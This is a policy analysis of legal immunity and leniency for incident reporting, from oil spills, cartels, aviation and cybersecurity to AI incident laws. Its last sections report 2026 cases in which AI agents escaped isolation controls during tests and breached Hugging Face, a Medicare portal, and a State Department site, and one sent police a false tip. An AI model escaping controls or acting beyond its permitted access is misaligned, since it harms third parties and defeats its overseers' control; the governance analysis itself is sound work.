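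Research on audits in Michigan was less encouraging. A facility there has to notify the state before it starts an audit if it wants immunity for what it finds, so the notices are a fairly good record of who audited and when. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on whether manufacturing facilities complied with hazardous-waste rules or on how likely they were to be inspected. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit.

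This result doesn't prove that audits are useless. Regulators see whether a facility complies only when they inspect it, so the data have gaps, and a real but modest effect could have gone undetected. Khanna and Widyawati (2011) found that facilities complied better with air-pollution rules if their parent company had an audit program. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012), by the Michigan researchers, tries to explain the disagreement. Khanna and Widyawati had looked at air pollution and at compliance in the same period, and had measured auditing at the parent company instead of the plant. When the Michigan researchers studied air-pollution compliance, the estimated effect of auditing changed depending on whether they controlled for how the parent company made decisions, which makes the estimate a weak basis for policy.

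Auditing also does not always lead to reporting, because a plant can audit itself, fix what it finds and tell nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that a regulator might reasonably count this as a success, although the Audit Policy gives no credit for it.

### State immunity laws and pollution

State audit laws allow a more direct test of whether immunity reduces harm, because states adopted different protections. Guerrero and Innes followed toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They controlled for fixed differences between industries in each state and for nationwide changes from year to year, so the estimates reflect what changed when a state adopted a law. They estimated the effects of audit privilege and complete immunity separately, and the last row of the table adds the two estimates.

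| State law | Effect on toxic emissions | Effect after allowing for the previous year's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | 15.7% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Complete immunity | 11.7% higher | 4.5% higher |
| Both | 4.0% lower | 3.6% lower |

Guerrero and Innes's explanation is that both protections encourage companies to look for problems, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent them. The later published version, *Self-Policing Statutes*, reports the same pattern. The 2008 version found lower emissions in states that only reduced penalties, much as EPA does, but the result was not statistically significant in every model.

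The last row matters because 20 of the 22 states with complete immunity also had privilege. By these estimates, a typical state with immunity had slightly lower emissions than it would have had with neither law. Only two states had immunity without privilege, and four had privilege without immunity, so the separate estimates for each law depend heavily on a few states. The data set has 22,408 observations, but the laws vary only between 50 states, so the evidence is weaker than you would expect from a sample that large.

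The emissions figures are also limited because companies report them themselves, and much of what they report is routine pollution that the law allows, not spills. Immunity might raise reported emissions by making companies more candid.

EPA opposed both state immunity laws and state privilege laws. If Guerrero and Innes are right, the effect on total emissions was a stronger reason to oppose immunity than privilege. But emissions figures don't measure the harm of keeping audit findings from the neighbors.

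### Cartel leniency

The best measurements of leniency's effects come from price-fixing cases. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began. It also protected that company's cooperating employees and allowed leniency in some cases after an investigation began. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller used two decades of federal cartel cases to estimate the program's effects.

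Nobody can count hidden cartels, so Miller used the timing of discoveries. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. The cases followed that pattern. Miller fitted a model to them and estimated that leniency raised the cartel detection rate by 62 percent and cut the formation rate by 59 percent.

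The reform applied to the whole country, so Miller had no comparison group, and his percentages depend on the model. Discoveries could have fallen later partly because the surviving cartels had learned to hide better. Even so, his study supports all three claims more strongly than any evidence from environmental law. A cartel is a serious offense, so confessions reveal serious events, and fewer cartels mean less harm to customers.

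Much of this effect probably depends on rivalry among cartel members, which has no equivalent in most spills. Each member knows that another could confess first and leave it to face the full penalty. If a company in a five-member cartel thinks the government has a 20 percent chance of finding the cartel on its own, and each of the four rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of confessing, it faces a chance of exposure of more than 47 percent. In the spill example from the previous section, silence cost more than reporting once the chance of discovery passed a third. The operator of a leaking tank has no rivals who might confess, so an offer of leniency leaves his chance of exposure at 20 percent.

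Sometimes another party does know about a spill. The co-worker who photographed the supervisor's valve could report it first, and so could the oil company whose barrels went missing from Summit's pipeline. But neither needs leniency, because neither caused the spill. A reward would give them a reason to report quickly, which would give the operator a reason to report before they did. Rewards for informants may therefore do more than reduced fines to create a race to report.

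Cartels are also deliberate, so leniency can prevent them as well as expose them. Companies may decide not to form a cartel if they expect a partner to confess. Accidental spills aren't planned with partners, so leniency can't prevent them in this way.

### Immunity for emergency notices

None of these studies examines use immunity for emergency notices, a subject that seems to have attracted far less research than voluntary disclosure. Their results may not carry over to such notices. A company using the Audit Policy has 21 days and usually a lawyer, and it can choose which violations to disclose. A supervisor reporting a release has only minutes, and the law already requires him to call.

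We can't tell whether immunity works just by counting spill reports. Dennis Epple and Michael Visscher faced a similar problem in their 1984 paper on oil spills and Coast Guard enforcement, *Environmental Pollution*. More monitoring uncovers spills that would otherwise go unrecorded, but it also deters some spills, so the recorded number can rise while the actual number falls.

In August 1990, Congress narrowed the immunity for oil spills but not the immunity for chemical releases under Superfund, which offers a possible test. If immunity makes people more willing to report, oil reports should have fallen relative to chemical reports afterward, especially for small spills that nobody else would have noticed. The comparison would be rough, because the same law raised the maximum prison term for failing to report an oil spill, and the Exxon Valdez spill had made the whole industry more alert.

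A researcher could also look at how quickly people called and how much they told the authorities, since immunity might affect both even when a spill is too large to hide.

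## Confidential reports and limits on regulators' use of them in aviation and cybersecurity

Use immunity lets the government keep a spill notice but limits how prosecutors can use it in court. Other reporting systems control who holds a report and what the holder may do with it. US pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees anything. European aviation law and two US cybersecurity laws let the authorities hold the report but restrict how they use it. The US aviation protection covers near misses but not accidents, whereas someone reporting a spill needs protection after the harm has begun.

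### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

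The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes pilots who break flight rules, started a reporting program in 1975. It asked NASA to run the program because it recognized that its own enforcement role would discourage trust, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA acts as a neutral holder, which receives reports but has no power to punish the people who file them. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

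### From the mistake to the waiver

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report after he flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens after a mistake like his.

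1. The pilot sends NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date he knew or should have known about it. A strip on the form carries his name and contact details.
2. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone him for details. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to the FAA or anyone else able to fix it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to him without keeping a copy. It deletes identifying details and destroys the original report.
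4. NASA adds some of the reports, without names, to a database that anyone can search.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, perhaps from the controller, it can still find that he broke the rule. He then produces the strip as proof that he reported in time, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension.

By the last step, only the pilot can show that he filed a report, so he reveals it only if he needs the waiver. Destroying the original also protects him from people the FAA does not control, because a lawyer can't subpoena a document that no longer exists.

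A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action. This protection is about as broad as derivative-use immunity, but it restrains a regulator instead of a prosecutor. The FAA's penalty waiver goes further because it applies even when all the evidence came from other sources. But the waiver appears only in an advisory circular, which has no legal force, so pilots have to rely on the FAA to keep its word, much as companies rely on the EPA under its Audit Policy.

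The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Since the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot who has used the waiver once usually can't use it again for five years. NASA passes any report of a crime or an accident to the FAA with the name attached. It also sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB.

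### What the volume of reports shows

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. It averaged about 400 a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Just over half of that month's reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots. Nearly 28,000 facilities used EPA's Audit Policy in 25 years. The waiver is only one possible reason for the difference, because an ASRS report is much easier to file than an EPA disclosure and far more people can file one.

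Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* whether immunity was the system's vital provision. Immunity probably matters most to pilots whose mistakes somebody else saw. In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report. A pilot who expects the FAA to find out anyway loses little by filing and may escape a suspension. But people also report hazards they did not cause. For example, after an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. Someone who reports a confusing marking may have no penalty to escape, so immunity can't explain that kind of report.

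The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. The FAA warns that NASA does not generally verify what people report and that many events go unreported, so the data are unsuitable for measuring trends, though they are better for spotting hazards.

Confidentiality limits what NASA can learn from reports. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it can't ask the pilot further questions, and nobody can tell whether one pilot has reported the same mistake a dozen times. NASA also has no authority to correct hazards, so the more than 8,150 alerts it had issued by April 2026 all depended on someone else to act.

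Accascina argues that the organization holding the reports should be public and noncommercial as well as neutral, and that it should publish the lessons but keep the reports themselves confidential. He was criticizing a proposed exchange for AI security incidents that gives no such role to an international public institution. His argument suits near misses, where the lesson matters more than who learned it.

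### Compulsory reports in European aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines protection for people who report with a duty to report. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. A separate voluntary channel covers everything else.

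Under the regulation, designated staff, rather than an outside body like NASA, handle the reports. They work independently of other departments and restrict access to names, and the national database contains no personal details. Authorities may use the reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame. Member states must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they learned of only through a report, and employers must not punish staff on the basis of a report. These protections do not cover willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

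A European pilot has weaker protection than an American one in some respects. If an authority learns of his violation from a controller as well as from his report, the ban on proceedings no longer applies, whereas the FAA would still waive the penalty. The ban also leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still act. But European employers have a duty not to retaliate, which would help someone like the tank-farm supervisor, who could lose his job for calling. Neither the ASRS waiver nor the Clean Water Act's immunity prohibits retaliation by an employer. Under international aviation standards, states should also protect safety data.

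### Limits on the use of cyber incident reports

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), agencies will share reports widely but may use them only for stated purposes. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, will have to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. According to the U.S. Code, CISA must make the information available to other appropriate federal agencies within a day. Unlike NASA, which protects pilots by keeping information from the regulator, CIRCIA relies on regulators not acting on the information they receive.

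The duty has not yet taken effect. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then expected to finish it in September 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though it encourages other organizations to report them too.

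*Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code already contains these protections. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use information about the incident that it obtained solely through a company's report to CISA to take enforcement action against that company. Nobody may use the report, or drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in an American court or regulatory proceeding, or demand them from the company before trial. Nobody can sue the company for submitting the report, which is also exempt from public-records laws.

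The word "solely" limits the first of these protections. If a bank's regulator also hears about the hack from a customer, it may act on what the customer said. The protection also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA, so a company that files one report instead of two may give up protection against that regulator.

Customers can still sue over the hack itself and obtain the server logs and the emails engineers wrote that night. A careful company will therefore write its CISA report separately from its ordinary investigation. It may also put less in its ordinary records, which would hurt its own engineers as well as the customers.

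CIRCIA also lets agencies use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising out of the incident. Congress presumably meant crimes by the hackers, but the text does not exempt the company or its staff. Although the report itself cannot be used as evidence, this provision seems to let prosecutors use it to find other evidence. People who report oil spills have much the same protection, but CIRCIA protects companies too.

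### When a company stays silent under CIRCIA

CIRCIA is unusually lenient with companies that report late. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it first asks for information. A company that answers gets the same protection as one that reported on time. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish failure to comply as contempt. According to the U.S. Code, CISA may give whatever it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators for use against the company.

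This avoids making silence the better choice for someone who has missed the deadline, but it also weakens the incentive to report on time. The enforcement provisions list no fine for missing the deadline, so a company can stay quiet, wait for CISA to ask, and then answer with full protection. In the earlier formula, the extra penalty for silence, *s*, is close to zero until CISA asks. CIRCIA has no equivalent of the Audit Policy's cutoff once an investigation begins, so companies may report late.

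### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information with the government and with one another. Its protections cover "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that hackers are using, and defensive measures against cyber threats. A company can often share an indicator without admitting that anyone broke into its own systems.

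The U.S. Code exempts this information from public-records laws and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange it for cybersecurity purposes. The act also blocks lawsuits over the sharing. Governments may not use the indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but a regulator could argue that a security failure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. CIRCIA omits the word "lawful", so companies can rely on its protection more safely.

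The 2015 act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), including once during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

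If the act expires, it still protects information that companies have already shared, so a lapse mainly affects new sharing. But a company deciding whether to build an automated feed needs to know that the protection will still exist next year. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, observed that without the act company lawyers could veto the sharing of threat information. The task force met in November 2026 and discussed how infrastructure firms could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CIRCIA would provide part of that protection once its rule takes effect.

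### How these protections compare with spill immunity

| Protection | Who has it | Whom it restrains | What others can still do with the underlying facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act immunity | The natural person in charge | Criminal prosecutors | Prosecute on other evidence, fine or sue |
| ASRS | A person who files with NASA | The FAA | The FAA can find a violation from other evidence, but waives the penalty if its conditions are met |
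| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Reporters and people named in reports | Aviation authorities and employers | Authorities can act on independent evidence; prosecutors can apply national criminal law |
| CIRCIA | The reporting company | Regulators, and anyone offering the report as evidence | Sue or regulate using other records |
| 2015 act | Whoever shares an indicator | Regulators, and people seeking public records or suing over the sharing | Sue over a hack or act on evidence from other sources |

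A rule like CIRCIA's would fill two gaps in spill law by protecting companies and by keeping the report out of a neighbor's lawsuit. The neighbor could still prove her case with maintenance records and water samples. The rule would probably do little harm to such lawsuits, because a bare notice of time and place seldom proves anything that a sample of the river would not. It would do more harm if the notice contained the only honest account of what went wrong.

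### A serious accident

Suppose two airline captains misread the same altitude clearance, and each has to climb sharply to avoid another plane. On the first flight, everyone is wearing a seat belt and no one is hurt. On the second, a flight attendant breaks an ankle, which makes the event an accident under federal rules. The first captain can report the mistake to NASA and avoid a suspension. If the second captain reports it, NASA sends his report to the FAA with his name on it, and the FAA may use it against him. His lawyer would probably tell him not to file.

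US aviation can stop protecting reporters at that point because a serious accident is hard to hide. The airline has to notify the NTSB immediately, and investigators can examine flight recorders and radar data. They will still learn that the captain misread the clearance, though he may not explain candidly why.

A spill can be both serious and easy to hide. If the tank-farm supervisor had found the valve open before any oil escaped, a confidential report to a neutral holder could have warned other tank farms at little risk to him. Once oil is in the river, the town needs to know its source within minutes, which is too soon for an analyst to screen a report and remove the identifying details. The location would also identify the company, since only one tank farm is a mile and a half upstream of the waterworks, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands.

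The European regulation handles the second captain better. Its protection from the regulator depends mainly on how badly he behaved, not on whether someone was hurt, so he can keep it after an accident if he made an honest mistake. That seems a better rule for getting reports of serious events, because a reporter usually knows whether he was reckless before he knows how much harm he has done. The rule is weakest in criminal law, because prosecutors are most likely to take an interest when people have died.

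CIRCIA's protections do not depend on the amount of harm either. A company that reports a hack that cut power to a city gets the same protection as one that reports the loss of a few files. Congress could offer these protections partly because a company that reports a hack is usually the victim of a crime. The same protections would be harder to justify for a company that reports a leak from a tank it neglected.

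## AI incident reporting laws and offers of leniency

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Developers that fail to report risk a fine, but none of these laws gives them immunity for what they report. Companies that are hacked will have the protections of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) once its rule takes effect, but a company whose own AI system did the hacking is in much the same position as the owner of a leaking tank, because it would be reporting harm that its own system caused.

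### What developers must report

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behavior by an AI system. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a data-breach law. But a company that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

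California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

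1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
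4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Only the fourth covers an event that has hurt nobody.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have tied reporting to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

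One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but not near misses. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Article 73 will have little effect until those rules apply.

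Article 55, which matters more to the leading AI developers, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and between two and 15 days to report other events, depending on the harm.

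| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE | Critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Each member state sets its own |
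| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

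### What the laws protect

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't get one through a records request. But the state may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and SB 53 does not restrict how they may use it. A report might show, for example, that the developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation of SB 53 with its own fine of up to $1 million.

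EU authorities must likewise protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and may still open a case against the company that reported. The AI Act does offer a weak form of leniency, because national authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement to them. Unlike EPA's Audit Policy, the act sets no specific reduction for self-reporting, so a company can't calculate in advance how much it would save. The provision also does not apply to the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models.

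Legislatures had less reason to offer immunity for reporting AI incidents than Congress had for reporting oil spills. The duty to report AI incidents falls on companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination, and the penalty for failing to report is a civil fine. Individual employees do not face prison under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

Individual engineers could still have reason to fear incident reports. In CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), lawmakers and lawyers debated whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to companies whose AI agents break into other people's systems. According to Merken and Scarcella, prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. An incident report explaining who had switched off which safeguard would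 help them build that case. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, but it gives them no immunity for their own part in an incident.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The formula from the section on failure-to-report penalties shows how far apart the California and EU fines are. Suppose a developer's agent has caused an incident that nobody outside the company has traced, and regulators would not fine the company for the incident itself. Reporting it would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. Staying silent would cost nothing unless someone found out, in which case the company would lose the same $50 million and also pay the penalty for not reporting.

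With California's maximum fine for one violation, reporting is cheaper than not reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 98 percent. The EU maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, and a fine of even a third of that would lower the threshold to 20 percent.

| Situation | Extra penalty for silence | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
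|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 98% |
| California, 20 violations | $20 million | 71% |
| EU, a third of the maximum fine | $200 million | 20% |
| The same, plus a $200 million fine for the poor safeguards behind the incident | $200 million | 56% |
| The same, with the fine for poor safeguards waived for companies that report | $200 million | 11% |

The second row is there because nobody has settled how to count AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. A faulty agent can repeat a mistake in hundreds of places in an afternoon, so the answer could greatly change California's maximum fine.

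As the last two rows show, leniency could matter where the fine for the underlying failure is large. Such a fine makes a company less willing to report, and waiving it for companies that report makes them much more willing. A California regulator that copied EPA's Audit Policy would have little to offer, because there is hardly any fine to waive and most of what a developer fears is outside the regulator's control.

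These figures assume that concealment does not increase the losses from lawsuits and damaged trust. If an exposed cover-up doubled those losses to $100 million, California's threshold would fall from 98 percent to about 50 percent. For the best-known developers, the added loss probably matters far more than the statutory fine.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report, like the pipeline company without sensors. Good monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some signs of an incident are visible only to customers, cloud providers or the companies that build products on a model, and none of these groups sees all of them.

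### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruder had reached its production infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and service credentials.

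An AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into another company, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

The officials' reading is easy to follow. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. That leaves the provision on deception. The state could argue that agents that get past isolation controls have subverted those controls. OpenAI could answer that escaping is different from deceiving, that the agents were in an evaluation at the time, and that breaking into one company doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it would need to win on only one of these points. The second is the weakest,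 because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested hacking.

RAISE uses the same definition, so presumably New York would not have required a report either, and the 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

The EU's rules fit the incident better because the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI objects that the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with others in the industry. GovAI says the voluntary investigations that followed the breach produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

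GovAI also describes how the public learned of this and similar incidents in 2026, including an attempt by AI agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies that the agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. That is a poor result for those laws, but some authorities may have known more than the public did, because confidential reports would not have appeared in the news.

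### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

This breach had minor effects and injured no one, so it probably would not have met California's definition either. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to an emergency office in Sacramento. SB 53 lets California share reports with its own agencies and the US federal government, but has no provision for telling a foreign government that its website has been hacked. The 24-hour rule comes closest because it directs the developer to whichever authority is appropriate, but it applies only when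 someone's life or safety is at imminent risk.

Australia's own data-breach law would not have filled the gap. It puts the duty to notify on the organization that holds the personal information, which in this case may not have noticed the break-in. The developer had the agent's logs and was better placed to know about it.

The dates do not show how long OpenAI knew about the breach before reporting it. If it found the breach in June and said nothing for three months, a short deadline and a serious penalty would have helped. If it found the breach in September while searching old logs, it may have reported promptly, and the problem was detection. Incident laws rarely require a company to publish both the date it discovered an incident and the date it reported it, though they easily could.

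Australian government agencies were also taking three months to report data breaches, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). It also took three months for the federal government to learn of the Medicare breach.

### The visa applications

Of the three cases, Anthropic's is the closest to voluntary self-reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October, along with other unintended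 actions by its models.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require that report, because nobody was hurt and the model does not seem to have deceived Anthropic. The model was trying to complete a task and took another route when the intended one failed.

In another of the episodes, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company would probably have met a 15-day legal deadline that starts at discovery.

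Soon after the October disclosure, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance that fits these events much better than SB 53 does. Its term "super intelligence control incident" covers cases where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's controls. Such a case counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An incident does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the outsider's instructions caused it. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting them to the three agencies.

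By this definition, the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach look like control incidents. The Medicare breach probably does too, if nobody told the agent to go there.

The guidance asks developers not only to send a notice but also to preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew would help prevent the next incident, but would be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew and when. CIRCIA deals with part of this problem by keeping out of court the documents that a hacked company creates solely to prepare its report. The federal guidance is voluntary and can't create a similar protection for developers.

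### The White House's demand, and its offer

President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, first addressed incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure. It told developers to report any incident involving their models at once and to repair the damage without delay, and it added a threat: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force formally adopted its charter that month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to tell federal officials about breaches and other incidents.

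No statute required developers to comply with the demand, and the task force did not specify a penalty. A developer that ignored the demand risked losing the administration's goodwill, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants government contracts. But that risk is hard to include in the formula and hard for a company's lawyers to weigh against a lawsuit.

In November the emphasis moved toward leniency, though accounts differ on who would benefit. The administration's statement on the task force's November 12 meeting, as reported in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), dealt with AI developers and critical infrastructure providers separately. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, while members discussed ways to let infrastructure providers come forward about vulnerabilities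 and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin drew the same distinction. As of that meeting, the task force was discussing options but had adopted no legal protection.

The 12-month figure comes from later accounts, including a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarized. The task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that existing security standards may be out of date because advancing AI makes attacks harder to defend against. The newsletter described the recommendation as limiting the liability of companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks.

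Two other accounts described the policy as leniency for AI companies. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), in the French technology publication LeMagIT, said the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software vendor Emergent, said the policy was meant to get AI companies to disclose critical incidents and that it reversed the October warning.

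The evidence better supports reading the leniency as meant for companies that suffer attacks. Reuters worked from the administration's statement, and the think tank's description agrees with it. Emergent's post gives the wrong date for the meeting. The reasoning for leniency also fits victims better. A bank can fairly say that last year's security standards did not anticipate this year's AI-powered attacks, but a developer whose agent broke into the bank can hardly use that excuse.

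But the two groups overlap. The recommendation as summarized covers companies that report cybersecurity incidents, without excluding AI developers. In July, OpenAI's models compromised both OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's. OpenAI could call itself a victim of the first intrusion and the source of the second, and an honest report would have to cover both. A regulator applying the recommendation would need to decide whether leniency covered the whole report.

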